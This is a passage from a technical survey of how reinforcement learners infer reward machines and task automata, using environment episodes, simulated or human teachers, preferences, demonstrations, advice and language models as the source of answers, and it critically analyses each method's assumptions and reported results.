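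*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) extends JIRP to agents that start with a rough idea of the labels and improve it as they learn. The agent holds a belief about which features are present where, and infers the machine from the labels it currently considers most likely. If those labels are wrong, there may be no machine that explains the rewards, and the search can take very long and produce ever larger machines. The method therefore needs an upper limit on the number of machine states, which a person must choose without knowing the task. The agent improves its labels by visiting the same state repeatedly, so the method is hard to use in continuous environments, where the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

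Shehab and colleagues go furthest, since their learner works from an expert's behaviour and needs no detectors, but other methods have to determine the reward on each transition. The learner's labels are also only symbols attached to cells. A person reviewing the machine sees that "symbol 2" must follow "symbol 1", and has to look up the cells behind each symbol to discover that the robot fetches coffee before it visits the guest.

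## Simulation experiments: the environment answers the queries

Unlike JIRP, which only revises its automaton when an episode contradicts it, L* chooses which label sequences to try. Around 2020, three groups ran L* with the environment in place of a human teacher. To find out whether a sequence completes the task, the agent tries to carry it out and observes the reward. To test a proposed automaton, the agent acts on it until an episode gives a reward that the automaton doesn't predict, and that episode is the counterexample. A query that a person could answer in seconds may take the agent hundreds of episodes, and the agent can't answer some queries at all.

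### Several answers from one episode

To learn the task of fetching coffee (c) and then climbing the stairs (s), L* needs 11 membership answers. If the agent can see after every step whether the task counts as complete, one episode answers several queries, one for each prefix of its trace. The trace cscs answers the queries for the empty trace, c, cs, csc and cscs. Three more episodes, csss, ccs and ss, supply the other six answers, so an agent with perfect control needs only four episodes.

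But if the episode ends as soon as the agent earns its reward, nothing can follow cs, so the agent can't produce csc, css, cscs or csss. The right answer to all four queries is "yes", since a completed task stays complete. An agent that tries each sequence for 500 episodes and then answers "no" uses 2,000 episodes to get four wrong answers. L* still finds a closed and consistent table with three states, but in the resulting automaton any label after completion leads back to the start, as if the guest wanted a new coffee. No episode can contradict this, and the error is harmless as long as episodes end with the reward, but it matters if somebody reuses the automaton for a robot that keeps working.

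### AFRAI-RL: rewarding the agent for finding the answer

Xu and colleagues' system, AFRAI-RL, learns a reward machine using the reinforcement learner as the teacher. Its membership queries contain both labels and rewards, for example "coffee with reward 0, then stairs with reward 1". The agent first searches its stored traces. If one of them begins with this exact sequence, the answer is "yes". If one has the same labels but different rewards, the answer is "no". The agent acts only if it can't answer the query from its stored traces.

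Random exploration would often fail to settle it. Suppose a wandering agent in the coffee office is equally likely to meet any of the five features next. It then produces the sequence coffee, couch, TV, stairs in one episode out of 625, and has a 45% chance of missing it in 500 episodes. AFRAI-RL therefore builds a small reward machine for each query, the query automaton, which pays the agent for each requested label in turn:

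| State | Label that earns a reward of 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | coffee | w1 |
| w1 | couch | w2 |
| w2 | TV | w3 |
| w3 | stairs | w4 |

Any other label gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The agent trains on this machine as it would on a real task. If it learns to reach the correct next feature 90% of the time, it produces the whole sequence in 66% of episodes.

An agent can collect all four of these rewards without answering the query. If it visits coffee, carpet, couch, TV and stairs, it collects all four because the query automaton ignores the carpet, but its trace doesn't begin with the queried sequence.

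AFRAI-RL keeps two Q-functions because a query may require behaviour that is useless for the task, such as climbing the stairs before fetching coffee. With a single Q-function, each new query would distort what the agent had learnt about its task. The agent updates one Q-function with rewards from the query automaton and uses it to answer membership queries. It updates the other with the environment's actual rewards and uses it to act on the current hypothesis and look for counterexamples.

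The experiments limit each membership query to 500 episodes. If the agent hasn't found the answer by then, it records "no" and adds the sequence to a list. If a later episode produces the sequence with the stated rewards, the agent changes the answer to "yes" and L* checks its table again.

Xu and colleagues prove that AFRAI-RL converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if episodes have at least a minimum length, which grows exponentially with the number of cells. JIRP has the same condition. In episodes that long, the agent eventually corrects every wrong "no" about a possible sequence. For an office with 108 cells, the condition requires over 10³³ steps per episode, while the agents in the tests had between 200 and 800.

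### What "88.8% faster" compares

The simulations tested AFRAI-RL on three tasks in a 9-by-12 office, with places called a, b and c, and two in a 21-by-21 grid modelled on Minecraft. At each step, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping to a neighbouring cell. The baselines were JIRP with a SAT solver, the 2019 method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, and PPO2, a deep reinforcement learning method that received a history of past states. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the number of episodes is the number of steps divided by the episode length.

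| Task | Steps per episode | Steps until AFRAI-RL's policy was optimal | Episodes | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, a, c | 200 | 0.2 million | 1,000 | None optimal within 1 million steps |
| b, c, a, then the same again | 800 | 1.8 million | 2,250 | None within 2 million |
| c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 4.0 million | 5,000 | JIRP after 4.5 million, others not within 6 million |
| Hammer: string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400 | 190,000 | 475 | None within 400,000 |
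| Spear: string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 400 | 170,000 | 425 | None within 250,000 |

Xu and colleagues summarise these results by claiming that AFRAI-RL converges at worst "88.8% faster than any of the baselines". They don't explain the figure, but it must refer to JIRP in the third task, the only one of the five in which a baseline converged. AFRAI-RL needed 4.0 million steps there and JIRP 4.5 million, a saving of about 11%. The 88.8% appears to be the share of JIRP's steps that AFRAI-RL used (4.0/4.5 = 0.889).

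AFRAI-RL's advantage is clearer on the other four tasks, but its size is unknown because training stopped before any baseline succeeded. Training on the spear task stopped after 250,000 steps, although JIRP had taken up to 400,000 steps on its own Minecraft tasks in 2019. The comparison also omits the state-merging version of JIRP, which produced those 2019 results.

The Minecraft tests also show little about unanswerable queries. AFRAI-RL found an optimal policy for the hammer after about 475 episodes, fewer than the 500 it is allowed for a single query, so it must have answered the queries it needed from stored traces or in a few attempts.

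### Queries about exact states and actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) uses L* without a labelling function. The alphabet consists of the environment's states and actions, so a query specifies every step of an episode, not only the order of the subtasks. The agent performs the actions in the query for as long as the episode matches it. If the episode deviates, the agent explores freely until the episode ends. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it answers "no".

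The number of attempts needed to answer a query depends on how reliably the agent's actions work. One of the two test environments is a five-by-five grid in which a robot cleans stains and picks up fruit. A move has its intended effect only 60% of the time, so the robot completes a five-move query in 8% of its attempts. For a ten-move query, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts and needs about 165 on average.

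The other environment is a row of slot machines. One rule rewards the agent for playing machine 1 four times in a row and then machine 3. There is only one state and every action works, so the agent can answer a query in a single attempt. Gaon and Brafman compared L* with state merging from the FlexFringe library. L* did much better on the slot machines, where state merging often returned automata that were wrong or too large.

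In the robot world, the results depended on the rule for the reward. Each run lasted 25 million steps.

| Reward for picking up fruit | L* | State merging |
|---|---|---|
| After cleaning all the stains | Little progress with the better of two learning algorithms | Good policy after about 8 million steps |
| The same, but paid three steps later | Poor policy | Optimal policy after about 3 million steps with Q-learning |
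| Directly after two moves to the right | Optimal policy within about 10 million steps | Stuck on a worse policy |

L* succeeded where the reward depended only on the last few actions, because the agent could produce such short sequences often enough to answer queries about them correctly. To find the rule about the stains, it had to answer queries about long sequences of exact positions, most of which it never produced. Gaon and Brafman report that L* then slowly learnt a large automaton overfitted to the map. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024), a later paper on learning reward machines, also describes their use of L* as sample inefficient.

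L* with a suitable learning algorithm provably converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that each step of a query has a positive probability and that the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. The first assumption fails when the environment rules out a sequence, and the second fails because the number of attempts is limited.

### A planner that knows the environment

The agent can answer queries more efficiently if it knows how its environment behaves and lacks only the reward rule. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) assume this in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*. A person has to supply the transition probabilities and the labelling function, and tell the agent that bare cells never change the reward machine's state.

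To answer a membership query, their program builds a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, i). Here s is the agent's state in the environment and i counts how many of the requested labels it has already seen in the right order. A wrong label sends the agent back to the start, which also keeps failed attempts short. The program STORM then computes the policy that is most likely to complete the sequence, or the one that needs the fewest steps on average, including restarts. If each attempt succeeds with probability α, the agent has the answer after n attempts with probability

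1 − (1 − α)^n.

With α at 30%, 13 attempts are enough for a 99% probability of at least one success. These attempts replace the training that AFRAI-RL needs for each query, but the agent must be able to restart at any time. A delivery robot, for example, can't do this because it can't undo a delivery.

Rens and colleagues tested the method on three problems, using the policy with the fewest expected steps. A treasure hunt needed 835 membership queries on average, a small grid with two labels needed 850, and an office robot needed 6,060. The office robot asks people in two offices whether they want mail or a doughnut, fetches the item and delivers it. A person would need about 17 hours to answer the office robot problem's queries at ten seconds each. The method earned clearly more reward than a deep Q-network that was told how many times each label had occurred but not in what order.

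They also report an average of 509 counterexamples for the treasure hunt, although its reward machine has five states and L* should need no more than one counterexample per state. They don't explain the difference, so it is unclear what they counted.

In two of the three problems, L* found a smaller machine than the designers had written, because some of their states were redundant. The smaller machine is easier to read, but a designer comparing it with her own has to work out that the two describe the same task.

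### Rewards that vary by chance

All these methods assume that the same sequence always earns the same rewards. If a guest tips the robot 80% of the time when the TV was already on and 60% of the time otherwise, one episode isn't enough to answer a query. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper et al., 2022) gives each transition of the machine a probability distribution over rewards. The agent repeats each sequence to estimate this distribution, and a statistical test determines whether two rows of the table differ. The paper also includes proofs about the algorithm's correctness and convergence.

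Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, shows how expensive repetition can be. To estimate a probability to within ε with a chance of error of at most δ, it is enough to produce the sequence

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

times. For an error of at most ten percentage points and δ at 5%, this gives 185 repetitions. An agent that completes the sequence in 66% of its episodes would need about 280 episodes for a single entry in the table. With fewer repetitions, the test may fail to separate the two kinds of guest, and L* would merge "TV on" with "TV off".

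### When no episode can give the answer

If a query concerns a sequence that the robot can't carry out, a person can still say what should happen after it. An agent that learns only by acting can't test the sequence, so it has to handle the query some other way.

| Method | What happens to a query that the agent can't answer |
|---|---|
| Gaon and Brafman | The agent answers "no" after a fixed number of attempts |
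| AFRAI-RL | The agent answers "no" after 500 episodes and corrects this if the sequence turns up later |
| Rens and colleagues | The algorithm has no step for this case, so the agent keeps trying |
| Dohmen and colleagues | A separate failure state takes sequences with too few samples |

The planner used by Rens and colleagues could recognise an impossible sequence immediately, because the best probability of completing such a sequence is 0. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can't tell an impossible sequence from a difficult one.

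Answering "no" to sequences the agent can't produce adds requirements to the learnt task. In the carpet grid, every cell next to the stairs has carpet, so the agent can't produce the sequence coffee, couch, TV, stairs. It answers "no" to that sequence and "yes" to the same sequence with carpet before the stairs, so L* adds a state for the carpet and makes it a requirement. Abate and colleagues' method instead removes the carpet from the task.

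Answering "no" has the same effect for every other sequence that the building makes impossible. If the agent can't reach the couch from the coffee machine without crossing a carpet, the automaton has to encode that too. It then describes the floor plan as well as the task, and every additional state leads to more queries, many of them about impossible sequences. Gaon and Brafman attribute the large automaton in their robot world to the same problem, since the agent could observe too few of the sequences that L* queried.

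After 500 failed episodes, "don't know" would be a more accurate answer, and the algorithm by Stan and colleagues can use it. The resulting automaton might include the carpet or leave it out, but it wouldn't need extra states just to reject impossible sequences.

Another solution is to ask only about sequences that can occur, as the active method that Shehab and colleagues published in April 2026 does. However, this method relies on an expert's behaviour instead of rewards, so it needs more demonstrations from the expert rather than more episodes from the agent.

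### No counterexample so far

AFRAI-RL searches for a counterexample until it finds one or somebody stops the training, because the environment can show that an automaton is wrong but never confirm that it is right. When training stops, the agent has an automaton that no episode has contradicted since L* proposed it.

How much this means depends on where the agent has been, which the automaton itself influences. If the automaton wrongly represents a second coffee as cancelling the first, the agent avoids the coffee machine once it has coffee. Only a random move can then take it back to the machine and expose the error. Random moves also become rarer during training; Gaon and Brafman lowered their share from 90% to 10%. With four possible moves, that reduces the chance of making three particular random moves in a row from one in 88 to one in 64,000. An error that shows only three steps off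 the usual route can therefore go undetected for a very long time.

In Rens and colleagues' method, a domain expert states an average reward per step that the agent should be able to achieve. After each new hypothesis, the planner computes the highest average that the hypothesis permits. If this is below the expert's number, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise the agent follows the best policy for the hypothesis and, with probability 1, either earns the predicted average in the long run or meets a counterexample. If the expert's number is achievable, the agent's long-run average therefore eventually reaches it.

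This guarantee covers the reward but not whether the automaton is correct. In the office problem, the best possible average reward per step is 0.383, and the expert's threshold was 0.3. If a hypothesis predicts an average of 0.31 and the agent achieves it, the agent can keep that hypothesis indefinitely, even if it leaves out a part of the task that would earn more reward. If the expert sets the threshold at 0.4, which is above the best possible average, the agent keeps searching at random even after it has found the correct machine. A person who can't write down the rules of a task may also find it hard to estimate its average reward per step. The experiments didn't test this, because Rens and colleagues calculated the best possible average from the correct machine and set the threshold at 78% to 92% of it.

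## Experiments with simulated human teachers: labels, preferences and demonstrations

A person can answer in seconds some queries that the agent cannot settle by running episodes. Several groups have therefore designed methods in which people label sequences, compare them, demonstrate the task or give advice. Most tests of these methods, however, used a program in place of the person. A program that has the correct automaton makes no errors from tiredness or from misreading a question, so these tests measure how many answers a method needs but not whether people could give them correctly.

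### Learning from comparisons

REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, works like L* but uses preference queries instead of membership queries. It learns a Moore machine, an automaton with an output on each state. If the only outputs are 0 and 1, the machine is a task automaton. REMAP can convert machines with more outputs into reward machines.

L* fills its observation table with zeros and ones, which a comparison can't supply. REMAP instead uses a symbolic observation table, with a variable in each cell, and turns the teacher's answers into constraints such as x₁ = x₂ or x₁ < x₂. L* also has to check which rows are equal, but rows with different variables never match. REMAP solves this with unification. When an answer shows that two variables are equal, REMAP puts them in the same class and replaces both with one representative throughout the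 table. After unification, the table has no more distinct variables than there are output values, and REMAP can check whether it is closed and consistent.

For the task of fetching coffee (c) and then climbing the stairs (s), the teacher first says that the empty trace λ, c and s are equally good. Unification leaves a single variable x, so the hypothesis has one state with the output x. Nothing yet determines whether x is 0 or 1. Suppose the constraint solver picks 0. The teacher returns the counterexample cs with its correct value, 1. From here REMAP adds the same prefixes and the same suffix as L*, and the upper part of the finished table looks like this:

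| Prefix | Followed by nothing (λ) | Followed by s |
|---|---|---|
| λ | x | x |
| c | x | y |
| cs | y | y |

The comparisons also give x < y. The only possible outputs are 0 and 1, so x must be 0 and y must be 1, and the hypothesis is correct. If the possible outputs were 0, 1 and 5, comparisons alone would allow three solutions, and REMAP might need further counterexamples to find the right one.

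Each counterexample either reveals the output of one more class or shows that the machine needs at least one more state. If the smallest correct machine has n states, REMAP therefore makes at most

n + |output values| − 1

equivalence queries, which is four for the two errands. If the longest counterexample has m labels, the table holds O(mn²) sequences, treating the numbers of labels and outputs as fixed. REMAP sorts these sequences with a randomised version of quicksort, so it needs

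O(mn² ln(mn²))

preference queries.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* tests REMAP on 14 tasks, four in an office and ten in a grid modelled on Minecraft, with 100 runs per task. A program with access to the true reward machine answered every query. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always learnt the correct machine, as its proof guarantees. For a table with N sequences, the number of preference queries was close to 0.21 · N ln N, or about 1,460 for 1,000 sequences and 19,500 for 10,000. L* would need one membership query per sequence, so replacing labels with comparisons raised the number of questions by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 for tables of these sizes.

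A second version of REMAP tests its hypotheses on random sequences instead. As the number of samples per equivalence query grew, the share of correct machines approached 100%, and agents trained on the learnt machines came to earn as much reward as agents trained on the true ones. The random sequences averaged five labels in length. If the coffee task with four errands has six equally likely labels, about 3% of such sequences complete it. A hypothesis that rejects everything would have a 44% chance of passing 25 samples, but only a 0.15% chance of passing 200. With five states and two outputs, REMAP may make six equivalence queries, so at 200 samples per query a person would have to check up to 1,200 sequences, which the program could do with very little computation.

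### What the teacher has to get right

REMAP's analysis and tests assume that the teacher's preferences are consistent and that she supplies the correct value of each counterexample. The second assumption weakens the case for using preferences, because the paper argues that people are better at comparing than at giving numerical values, and a teacher who says "this sequence should earn 5" is giving a numerical value. The paper also describes weaker feedback, such as "the value isn't 0", but does not analyse or test it.

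The first assumption requires the teacher to treat all failures alike, but a person may well give credit for partial progress. If she prefers c to λ and cs to both, she ranks three sequences in strict order, which requires three output values. With only two, the constraint solver finds no solution and REMAP cannot produce a hypothesis. If the designer allows a third value, REMAP learns a machine that rewards the agent for fetching coffee, which may not be what the teacher meant.

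REMAP also compares only the final outputs of each sequence. In the tests, a completed task leads to a halting state, which has the output 0 in the paper's worked example. Under that rule, "coffee, stairs" is better than "coffee, stairs, coffee", because the longer sequence ends with an output of 0. A human teacher would probably call the two equally good, since the guest gets her coffee either way. The teacher would need instructions to judge only the final step and would have to follow them in every comparison.

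*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem with partial progress by using a looser definition. It calls a preference membership-respecting if it never ranks a failure above a success. The teacher may rank failures among themselves, and successes among themselves, however she likes. She may also call two sequences incomparable. A person who gives credit for fetching coffee satisfies this definition.

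This freedom weakens the evidence the learner receives. Two sequences can both succeed, both fail, or differ in either direction. If the teacher prefers the second, the learner can rule out only the case in which the first succeeds and the second fails. In REMAP's setting with two outputs, the same answer would show that the first fails and the second succeeds. If the teacher calls the sequences equally good, both must have the same outcome, and "can't compare" rules out nothing. Comparisons alone can never exclude an automaton that accepts every sequence, because no answer rules out both sequences succeeding. The learner therefore also needs some membership queries.

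### Choosing between labels and preferences

Shah and colleagues let the designer state how much effort each kind of answer takes. The total cost is

a · (membership queries) + b · (preference queries),

where a is the cost of a label and b the cost of a preference. If people find it four times as hard to judge one sequence as to compare two, a is 4 and b is 1.

The learner encodes all answers as constraints for a SAT solver, as JIRP does with its traces. A preference adds the constraint that if the state reached by the less preferred sequence is accepting, the state reached by the preferred one is too. At each turn, the learner generates two automata that satisfy all the constraints, along with a few sequences on which the automata disagree. From these sequences it picks the most informative membership query and the most informative preference query, then decides which to ask.

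A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options works best, makes this choice. It combines two rules. A pessimistic rule rates each query by its worst possible answer, ignoring "can't compare". A historical rule rates it by how well queries of that kind have done so far, so it turns away from preferences if the teacher keeps saying that she can't compare. The bandit gradually gives more weight to whichever rule has done better, then draws the query at random, with better-rated queries more likely. It measures success by the loss

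(cost of the query / larger of a and b) × (share of candidate automata that remain).

With a at 4 and b at 1, a label that halves the candidates has a loss of 0.5. A preference that halves them has a loss of only 0.125, so the bandit rightly favours it. But a preference that eliminates nothing has a loss of 0.25, still lower than the useful label's. Once a is more than twice b, the formula can therefore reward the learner for asking for preferences that eliminate nothing. The learner still asks for labels sometimes because its choice is partly random.

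In the main experiment, a robot starts with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a charging point, and has to learn that after stepping in water it must dry itself before charging. A program answered all the queries. Its preferences came from a randomly generated order that was consistent with membership and left about one pair in ten incomparable. As the effort assigned to each label increased, the learner asked for fewer labels and more preferences. Each time that effort doubled, the learner needed an average of 2.03 extra preferences for each label it saved, so the exchange is worthwhile if labelling one sequence takes a person more than about twice the effort of comparing two.

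Shah and colleagues also ran a version of L* on this task. It needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries that the robot couldn't answer from its prior knowledge. Their own learner asked more questions overall, but at a label cost of 4 it needed fewer than 11 labels. It made as many equivalence queries as L*, so preferences did not reduce how often the teacher had to answer the hardest kind of question.

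### When the exchange pays

Further tests used the seven Tomita languages, a long-standing benchmark of small automata over two symbols. A program again answered the queries, this time using a preference order designed by hand to be informative. For example, of two failing sequences, it preferred the one that took longer to become hopeless. The table gives the average number of queries when a label costs 8 and a preference costs 1. The last two columns apply the cost formula to these averages, leaving out equivalence queries, which were equally frequent with and without preferences.

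| Language | Labels, if the learner asks only for labels | Labels in the mix | Preferences in the mix | Cost with labels only | Cost of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
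| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

The mix more than halved the cost for language 5, but it raised the cost for languages 4 and 7, which need the most labels and where help would be most valuable. Preferences were less useful when labels cost less. The mix reduced the cost for four languages when a label cost 4, for two when it cost 2, and for none when labels and preferences cost the same.

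The results for larger versions of language 4 suggest that the choice between queries is partly responsible. For an automaton with six states, the learner asked for 32.4 labels and 34.6 preferences when both cost 1. When labels cost 8 and preferences still cost 1, it asked for 23.6 labels and 218.6 preferences, a total cost of 407. The original mix would have cost only 294. The learner used about 21 extra preferences for each label it saved, although a label cost only as much as eight preferences. One would expect this kind of waste from a loss formula that favours low-cost but useless questions. Shah and colleagues also see room for improvement in how the learner selects its queries, since the number of preferences varied widely between runs.

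A learner may also need few labels because it gets most of its information from equivalence queries. In another test, the automaton had to recognise whether the length of a sequence is a multiple of 40. The learner found all 40 states with about 19 labels and 8 preferences, but it also made an average of 22.6 equivalence queries. A program can answer these by comparing two automata directly to find a counterexample, whereas a person would have to notice that an automaton with dozens of states counts incorrectly.

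### Contradictory answers

Shah and colleagues allow for teachers who change their minds or misread questions. Their method detects two kinds of contradiction. The teacher may prefer one sequence to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Or she may prefer a sequence she labelled a failure to one she labelled a success. In either case, no automaton satisfies all the constraints, and the SAT solver returns a small set of the teacher's answers that can't all be true. The program can drop these answers or ask her to correct them.

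Suppose the teacher has said that cs completes the task and ccs doesn't, and then says that she prefers ccs to cs. Her mistake was to reject ccs, but the solver can't identify which answer is wrong. If the learning program drops all three answers, it loses two correct ones and has to ask more questions to replace them. In a test on language 6, the number of queries rose as the simulated teacher's error rate increased.

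The method can't detect mistakes that cause no contradiction, such as those from a consistent misunderstanding of the task. Checking the finished automaton on additional sequences helps only if whoever classifies them doesn't share the misunderstanding. REMAP has no comparable safeguard, and its paper leaves inconsistent preferences to future work.

### A demonstrator who acts out the queries

Some people can carry out a task more easily than they can judge descriptions of it. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses such a person as the teacher for L*. Its method, ATIG-DIRL, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

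L* generates a sequence of subgoals, such as "coffee, couch, stairs". The demonstrator carries it out, and the environment signals whether the task is complete. If it is, the demonstrator repeats the sequence several times, and the recordings become training data. The demonstrator contributes skill at acting but doesn't need to know the rule behind the task. With a skilled demonstrator, the agent also avoids the training that AFRAI-RL needs for each query.

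When L* proposes an automaton, ATIG-DIRL builds the product MDP and trains a neural network to assign rewards to its states and actions that make the demonstrations likely. It then runs the resulting policy and accepts the automaton if the policy completes the task often enough. Otherwise, it simulates more episodes until it finds one that the automaton misclassifies, and returns that episode as the counterexample.

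The experiments simulate an aircraft flying over regions of buildings, trees, barrels and stones. In the hardest of the three tasks, the aircraft must visit these four kinds of region in that order and then return to the buildings. Any deviation means failure. One intermediate automaton accepted the correct route but also accepted a route that went wrong at the second stop and then started again. ATIG-DIRL corrected this error, and it found the right automaton for every task within three rounds.

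In ten new environments, the agent completed the hardest task in 96% of attempts. An agent with a flag for each kind of region it had visited completed it in only 11%, because the route includes the buildings twice. On the easiest task, which has no such repetition, the agent with flags did almost as well as the first agent (93% compared with 95%).

The paper doesn't identify the demonstrator and reports no human participants. It also doesn't give the number of queries, but with seven automaton states and four kinds of region, learning requires answers about at least 29 different sequences. The demonstrator must fly each sequence unless the program reuses earlier recordings, and must fly the successful ones several times.

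Asking for actions instead of judgements also loses one of the main advantages of a human teacher. ATIG-DIRL records "no" for any sequence that is impossible to carry out. In the carpeted grid, it would therefore make the carpet a requirement even if the demonstrator knew that it didn't matter.

### Learning from one or two demonstrations

A single demonstration provides information about the task beyond the fact that it succeeded. If someone standing beside the stairs walks across the room to the coffee machine before climbing them, the detour suggests that coffee is part of the task. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents DISS, an algorithm based on this reasoning that doesn't require the teacher to answer any questions.

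For each candidate task, a planner computes how a mostly rational agent would act. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln P, where P is the probability that such an agent would produce it. DISS looks for the automaton with the lowest value of

size + θ · surprise,

where size is the length of the automaton's description and θ sets the weight of the evidence. Suppose an agent whose task is simply "reach the stairs" would make the detour with a probability of 1%, while an agent whose task is "coffee, then stairs" would make it with a probability of 50%. The surprise is 4.6 under the first task and 0.7 under the second. With θ at 1, DISS prefers the second automaton if its description is less than 3.9 units longer. A second demonstration with the same detour would double this allowance.

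There are infinitely many automata, so DISS needs to know where to look. It repeats three steps:

1. It picks a small automaton that fits its current list of labelled paths. The list is empty at first.
2. It uses the planner to find a path whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
3. It adds this path to the list with the reversed label.

In the example, if the task were "reach the stairs", it would be surprising that the person didn't go straight there. DISS therefore provisionally labels the direct path a failure, which rules out the automaton for "reach the stairs". No one has confirmed this label and it may be wrong, so DISS regularly returns to one of the best candidates it has found and continues from there.

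The experiments use an eight-by-eight grid and the rule about water, drying and charging that Shah and colleagues later used. The demonstrations were one or two fixed example paths, and the paper mentions no participants. In one path, wind pushes the agent into water, and the agent visits a drying tile before heading for a charger. In the easier test, DISS was given only the beginning of this path, along with the requirement that the agent avoid lava and reach a charger. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the harder test, it was given two complete paths and no prior information about the task, and its best automaton improved sharply after about 15 iterations. DISS learnt the drying rule in both tests. It found good candidates in far fewer iterations than a search through all automata in order of size, or a version of DISS that chose at random where its new paths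 should leave the demonstrations.

DISS requires very little effort from the teacher, but it relies on strong assumptions. The teacher has to act almost rationally and pursue only the task, and the planner needs a model of how the environment behaves. If she walks to the coffee machine to greet a colleague, DISS may infer that the task requires coffee. Shehab and colleagues' learner avoids drawing such conclusions from a single path, but it needs the probability of each of the expert's actions after many different paths.

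The learnt automata still differed from the true one on some sequences. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the grid and the planner's limit of 15 steps, which made different tasks produce practically the same behaviour. Demonstrations can't distinguish such tasks any better than the agent's own episodes can. In the carpeted grid, DISS would choose the smaller automaton, which omits the carpet.

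### Advice that may be wrong

*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvisoRL, an algorithm that lets a person who can't specify the whole task express what they know about it as a set of DFAs. This advice may be incomplete or even incorrect, and AdvisoRL combines it with what the agent learns from its episodes.

Even simple advice can rule out many automata. In the example with two errands, "no reward without coffee" eliminates 27 of the 54 three-state automata that fit the agent's first four traces. These are the ones in which climbing the stairs twice is enough to earn the reward. Adding "no reward without the stairs" leaves 18. Neither piece of advice specifies the order of the errands, and the person doesn't have to judge any sequences.

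In Neider and colleagues' experiments, well-chosen advice reduced the number of training steps the agent needed to reach an optimal policy, and it cut the time to compute the reward function by up to two orders of magnitude. These savings in machine time don't account for the time a person would need to write the DFAs. The person would also have to be able to express their knowledge as an automaton, although in later work a language model does this.

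The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, and Neider and colleagues explicitly allow for incorrect advice. Fica and Otop's rewriting rules, by contrast, must be true. Advice about rewards is easier to correct than these rules. If the adviser wrongly claims that an agent can't earn the reward after passing the coffee machine twice, a single rewarded episode with the labels c, c, s disproves the claim.

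The agent may take a long time to produce that episode, because the advice discourages it from passing the coffee machine again. Wrong advice can therefore delay learning by many episodes even when it doesn't affect the final policy. Advice that is true but not very informative, such as "no reward on the very first step", doesn't carry this risk, so an adviser who is unsure of a restriction is better off leaving it out.

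## Experiments with language models in the teacher's place

The simulated teachers in the previous section used the true automaton to answer queries. A language model has only a description of the task in words, so it can misunderstand the task, as a person can. In some experiments, a learning algorithm sends its membership queries to the model, while in others the model writes the whole automaton.

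### Yes, no or unsure

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, added a language model to DISS, the algorithm that learns from one or two demonstrations. The task is the one from the DISS experiments. A person writes its three rules in words (reach a charging tile, avoid lava, dry off after water before charging) and supplies two demonstrations. The language model is Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from December 2023. Each round has four steps:

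1. The learner finds the two smallest automata that fit all the labelled sequences so far, and picks a sequence on which they disagree. It also asks about some random sequences.
2. The model receives the description, the labelled sequences and the new sequence. It may reason freely, but the program restricts its final answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure".
3. The learner adds a "yes" or "no" to its labelled sequences. After "unsure", it asks about something else.
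4. When the learner has used up its queries, DISS scores the smallest remaining automaton against the demonstrations. It then proposes labels that would make the demonstrations less surprising, and these go into the next round.

The method makes no equivalence queries, so it returns a small automaton that fits the labels, whether or not they are right.

The option to answer "unsure" is important because a description rarely covers every case. Without it, the model often gave a definite "yes" or "no" after its reasoning had ended in doubt. The learnt automaton then contained rules that neither the text nor the examples supported. Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results, especially in a version that used L* as the learner. L* queries many sequences that make little difference to the result, and each query is another chance for the model to make up an answer. The program also recorded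 "unsure" as "no" for L*, because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues knew of no version that could handle a missing answer. The 2026 algorithm by Stan and colleagues can handle missing answers. Asking about disputed sequences worked at least as well as L* in every setting.

Without queries to the language model, the method is plain DISS, and no run found an automaton that scored as well as the true one within the allowed rounds. More queries generally led to better scores, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. Even when the text contained all three rules, the learner still needed 5 to 15 rounds of correction from the demonstrations. When the text left out the drying rule, the version that asked about disputed sequences did only slightly worse, because the demonstrations made up for the missing rule.

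This evidence comes from one task on one grid. The score measures how small an automaton is and how well it explains the two demonstrations, not whether it is correct. The paper doesn't report what share of runs found the right automaton or what share of queries the model answered correctly. The number of queries is also high. At 32 per round, 15 rounds can require 480 answers, which would take a person 80 minutes at ten seconds each.

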